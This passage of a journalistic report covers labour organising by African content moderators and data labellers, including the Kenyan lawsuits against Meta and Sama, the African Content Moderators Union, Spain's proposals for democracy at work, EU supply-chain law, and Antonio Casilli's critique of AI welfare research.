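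Casilli has long argued that employers exploit the fear of machines. He told Marsili that talk of inevitable automation had served for two centuries to "squeeze the workforce and silence its demands". An employer can threaten to replace workers before the machine is ready. But when software can do the job, the threat is real, and workers might do better to bargain over how the company introduces the software, for instance by demanding notice, retraining or a right to refuse.

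### Voice and ownership in Spain

A committee advising the Spanish government has proposed a right of that kind. Spain's labor ministry set up the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, and Casilli testified to it in May 2025. In *I Contributed to International Report on Democracy at Work*, he writes that he spoke about informal work and global supply chains, drawing on DiPLab's fieldwork in Africa, Latin America and Asia. He told the committee that AI appears to come from the rich countries where technology companies have their headquarters, while data production remains concentrated in poorer ones.

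The committee presented its report, *Two Promises to Those Who Work: Voice and Ownership*, in Madrid on 2 February 2026. According to Democratizing Work's *#DW #15 Newsletter* (2026), the committee wants workers to have seats on company boards, a share in decisions and more access to their companies' capital. It also wants works councils to have the right to help design the AI systems that a company introduces and to consent to them. These are the committee's proposals, and Casilli was a witness, not a member.

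The labor minister, Yolanda Díaz, welcomed the report and promised to open social dialogue on it. The newsletter calls this a breakthrough, but the newsletter comes from a movement that the committee's chair, Isabelle Ferreras, co-founded, and a promise of talks does not guarantee a law.

A right to consent to AI would give employees bargaining power over automation, because the company could not introduce AI without their agreement. It would do less for the data workers Casilli spoke about, because a works council normally represents a company's own employees, not annotators who work through a platform or an outsourcing firm. Unless the right also covered suppliers, a works council in Madrid could approve an AI system without hearing from anyone in Antananarivo who had labelled its data.

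## Kenya's content moderators and organising across borders

Content moderators in Nairobi have used a union and the courts to seek better treatment. Like the Telus moderators in Essen, they had an employer and a shared office. But their employer was an outsourcing firm, and Meta, which paid for the work, denied that the moderators were its workers.

### The lawsuits against Meta

Sama, a San Francisco company, handled most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa from its Nairobi office. Coda Story (2023) reports that a moderator there had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each post and reviewed hundreds in an eight-hour shift. One moderator, who had taught science at a university in Ethiopia, recognised friends among the victims in a video of a massacre. Sama said its Kenyan moderators earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax.

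Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated content for Sama, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, poor mental health support and union-busting. Sama's moderation work for Meta ended in January 2023, while his case was still pending, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. Nothias writes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that Meta closed the operation, whereas Coda Story reports that Sama ended the agreement. The difference matters because the moderators say they lost their jobs for complaining and trying to form a union, and that allegation is harder to make against Meta if Sama ended the agreement.

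In March 2023, 183 moderators went to court, alleging among other things that Meta had told Majorel, which took over the work, not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over a company based abroad, and that it had never employed the moderators. The labour court rejected the first argument in April. A judge also found that Meta was the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. In June, interim orders required Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide psychiatric care.

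The two sides tried mediation that August, but the talks failed in October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. According to Africanews (2023), the companies' lawyers told the court they had thought the talks were going well until she wrote to them in protest. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024, but the moderators were still waiting for a trial in February 2026, when the court postponed the hearing again. One of them, Kiana Monique Arendse, said in AllAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* that the long dispute had made it harder for her to find work. In April the court ordered a Meta official, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination. According to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), the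 moderators dispute her sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The order was a procedural step in the case, which now combines Motaung's suit with that of the other moderators. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

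Most news reports put the moderators' claim at $1.6 billion, but that may be a mistake. Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the size of a fund that victims of online hate speech want from Meta in a separate Kenyan case. Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* puts the moderators' claim at 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million. Even the lower figure would be over $1 million per moderator. By comparison, BusinessLIVE reports that Facebook's 2021 settlement with moderators in California was $85 million for more than 10,000 people, an average of less than $8,500 each.

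Money would compensate the people who lost their jobs but change little for those who do the work now. Motaung's suit could do more for current workers, because he also wants outsourced moderators to have the same pay and healthcare as Meta's employees, and the right to unionise. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the moderators' claims and say they had professionals on site to look after mental health. Meta also says it requires its contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support".

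### A union that cannot yet bargain

On 1 May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form what became the African Content Moderators Union (ACMU). Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, and the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya helped them. James Oyange, who had lost his job at Majorel a few weeks earlier, told Coda Story that he was stunned to find moderators at other companies facing the same problems. Casilli argues that enforced silence keeps workers from discovering that they share these problems.

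By October the organisers counted about 400 members. Motaung told BusinessLIVE that registering the union was a long process and that workers feared for their jobs. Some joined in secret. Sama said it had "applauded" the union's formation and would happily engage with it.

Under Kenyan law, an employer must recognise a union for bargaining once it represents a simple majority of the employees who could join it. The ACMU's 400 members worked for several firms, and some had already lost their jobs at Sama. Members who keep their membership secret are also little help in proving a majority. The five people on the union's steering committee, who co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, have all left Sama or Majorel, which they attribute to retaliation. As former employees, they can speak freely but can't strike at those companies.

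The union seems to have made little progress towards bargaining since. In March 2025, Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* said that data workers who challenge their employers often stand alone because no bargaining unit defends them. In June 2026, AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* still described moderators as "beginning to establish" the ACMU.

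A Kenyan court ruling that month could help. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace. For moderators, though, someone would first have to negotiate an agreement. If only an agreement with the client, Meta, could cover them, Meta would have to bargain in a country where it says it has no presence.

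Kenya's data labellers have since formed their own group, the Data Labelers Association. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then start a second job posing as an AI sex bot. The second job is an example of what Casilli calls imitation. According to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, the association wants better pay and mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. It recently held a large event in a Nairobi park to sign up members.

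The association's president, Joan Kinyua, told the AI Now Institute that "naming and shaming" works where laws fail, because technology companies do not want bad publicity. The tactic suits a young organisation because it does not require an employer's recognition. It is also risky, since a client embarrassed by its contractor can end the contract.

### Casilli's part

Casilli has studied Kenyan data workers and helped film them. He told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that he had met Faustine Makira, the former data worker in *In the Belly of AI*, again in Kenya a few months earlier. He also said that some data workers had killed themselves or "died in mysterious ways" connected to their work. He said he and his colleagues were documenting such deaths, particularly in Kenya, and trying to work with the families. He gave no names or numbers in the interview, so outsiders can't yet judge how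 strong the connection is.

In the same interview, he said that more and more workers were willing to talk to his team and were "also organizing to protect their rights". He has good access to such workers, but this was an impression from fieldwork, and he did not say how many had joined a union or gained anything by organising.

In *The Rank Hypocrisy of “AI Welfare”*, a blog post from September 2025, Casilli writes that lawyers and police harassed the film crew in Kenya to prevent them "from even speaking to union leaders". The post doesn't name the union or the lawyers' client. If his account is right, somebody thought it worthwhile to silence the union leaders even though they had no power to bargain.

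### Unions for machines

The post itself is Casilli's furious response to a *Wired* article asking whether AI should be able to strike and join unions. The article covered model welfare, a small field that studies whether AI systems might be conscious and deserve moral consideration. Casilli calls model welfare a "red herring" and argues that the companies behind it have spent years fighting unions and underpaying moderators. If they cared about welfare, he says, they would "start with human workers" by providing living wages, collective bargaining and safety. He compares them to Nike asking the public to forget sweatshop workers and think about the rights of sneakers.

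Casilli also attacks Eleos AI, a non-profit behind the 2024 paper *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. He is right that it has ties to Anthropic. Kyle Fish, one of the paper's co-authors, went on to lead Anthropic's work on model welfare. But Casilli calls Fish the lead author, when the lead authors were Robert Long of Eleos and Jeff Sebo of New York University. Casilli also says that Eleos has a "sizeable for-profit branch", without naming it. Eleos describes itself as a non-profit research organisation.

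People can care about both model welfare and the treatment of content moderators. A company can pay a few researchers to study whether its model has experiences and also insist that its contractors treat moderators decently. Whether a machine can suffer also doesn't depend on how anyone treats a moderator in Nairobi. To object, Casilli would have to argue that attention is scarce and that model welfare takes it away from workers. That's possible, but the post doesn't identify a law or a union campaign that lost support this way.

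The charge of hypocrisy is stronger, but he would need to make it company by company, because Meta's record in Kenya doesn't show how Anthropic treats its data workers. His argument about priorities is stronger still. Moderators have described their nightmares, panic attacks and depression in detail, while nobody yet knows whether a language model can be harmed.

### When the work moves

After Sama stopped moderating for Meta, the work first went to Majorel, which also had offices in Nairobi. Accra, in Ghana, has since become another base for this work. Heyworth's student policy report *Wellbeing in Crisis* names Accra and Nairobi as key locations for Meta's outsourced moderation. The timing fits the fear that clients leave when workers organise, but it doesn't prove that Meta chose Accra for that reason.

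Moderators who speak languages such as Tigrinya are hard to replace, but this gives them limited protection. Sama brought speakers of many African languages to Nairobi, and another firm could bring them to Accra. Migrants also take a bigger risk by organising. Nothias notes that many of the people who lost their jobs in 2023 were left without work permits, and the former science teacher from Ethiopia could not safely go home, where he had been imprisoned and tortured.

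The moderators allege in court that they earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 in Europe and the United States. If a union doubled the Kenyan rate, Meta would still pay about a quarter of what it pays in those countries. That leaves room for a raise if Meta's alternative is hiring in California, but much less if it can hire in another African city with similar wages and no union.

Moderation jobs in richer countries are not safe either. More than 2,000 moderators in Barcelona lost theirs in 2025 when Meta ended its contract with Telus. Casilli discussed the case in "Where Have Barcelona's Facebook Moderators Gone?", a lecture at the business school ESADE on 30 May that year. The case is a poor test of whether organising drives work away, because Meta had announced looser moderation rules that January and some of the work may have disappeared rather than moved.

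Workers in Nairobi faced a second, larger round of layoffs in April 2026. By then Sama had stopped doing content moderation and was labelling AI data for Meta. WHIO reports that Meta ended the contract and that Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs. Sama said it had tried to keep the work.

Thirty former workers give a different account in a lawsuit they brought that summer, which Muthoni (2026) covers in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. They say they had to label sexual and violent videos, including footage from Meta's smart glasses. One of them says that when news of the project leaked, Sama threatened staff over confidentiality and then declared their jobs redundant. The former workers want the court to void the non-disclosure agreement and award them 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million.

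Both accounts could be true, since a leak might have led Meta to end the contract. This makes retaliation hard to prove in outsourced work, because the contractor can show the court a real loss of business and the client doesn't have to explain to the workers why it left.

### Making the client responsible

Casilli's point that platforms can send work beyond a national union's reach also applies to Meta and its contractors. Host governments may also have little wish to help. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has effectively sided with Meta. Kinyua says that a law passed in 2024 lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company. (The 30 workers named Meta in their suit anyway.)

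Supply-chain law is meant to get round this by putting a duty on the client, wherever its contractors are. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and act on them. That duty would still apply if the work moved from Nairobi to Accra.

The EU has since weakened the directive, which will apply from July 2029. Under a deal negotiated in December 2025, it covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with at least that much turnover in the EU. Meta's European turnover is far above the threshold, so the change in size limits does little to help it. The deal hurts moderators more by dropping a common EU rule on civil liability. A worker in Nairobi seeking damages would have to rely on the national law of whichever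 member state she could sue in.

The directive would also have to work far down the chain of contractors. In the voice-assistant job that Casilli and his colleagues traced, a client that questioned only its first contractor would learn nothing about the worker in France.

### Alliances across borders

The ACMU and PersonalData.IO, a Swiss-based NGO, spent seven months from August 2024 mapping Africa's data-work industry and surveying workers. They identified 17 major firms and found data work in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Union members supplied much of the information from their own experience. Organisers can use the map to see where else they might find allies, or where their own jobs might move.

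Kinyua says she and others started the Data Labelers Association after a German works council visited Kenya and they saw what it had achieved for its workers. The German moderators could offer an example but not their legal rights, because those come from German law, which requires employers to deal with works councils.

Members of German works councils also met the ACMU's founders and Kenyan data labellers at a gathering in Nairobi. SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* sets out the eight demands they agreed on. They want technology companies to:

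- employ moderators directly, on long-term contracts
- abolish the non-disclosure agreements that silence workers
- provide access to independent mental health clinicians around the clock
- let organisers meet employees without intimidation
- apply the same standards for benefits and conditions worldwide.

Direct employment would make the biggest difference, because Meta could no longer argue that another company employed the moderators. The demand for equal standards is more awkward because, if it came to include equal pay, it would end the wage gap that brought the work to Kenya, and German moderators might gain more from that than Kenyan ones. Both groups would benefit from minimum standards high enough to stop companies from playing sites off against each other, but low enough to keep the jobs in Nairobi.

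In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi with UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions. The alliance lets them compare contracts and make the same demands of the same clients. Casilli's network of scholars, INDL, can help document working conditions, but it has no members who could go on strike.

Governments, employers and unions at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, also negotiated a convention on platform work in 2025 and 2026. Such a convention binds only the countries that ratify it. It is also better suited to people who find tasks through an app than to moderators employed by an outsourcing firm.

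An alliance could put pressure on Meta if moderators in Accra refused work that the company had moved from Nairobi. To protect people they may never have met, they would have to turn down jobs they need, and Meta could still look for a third city.
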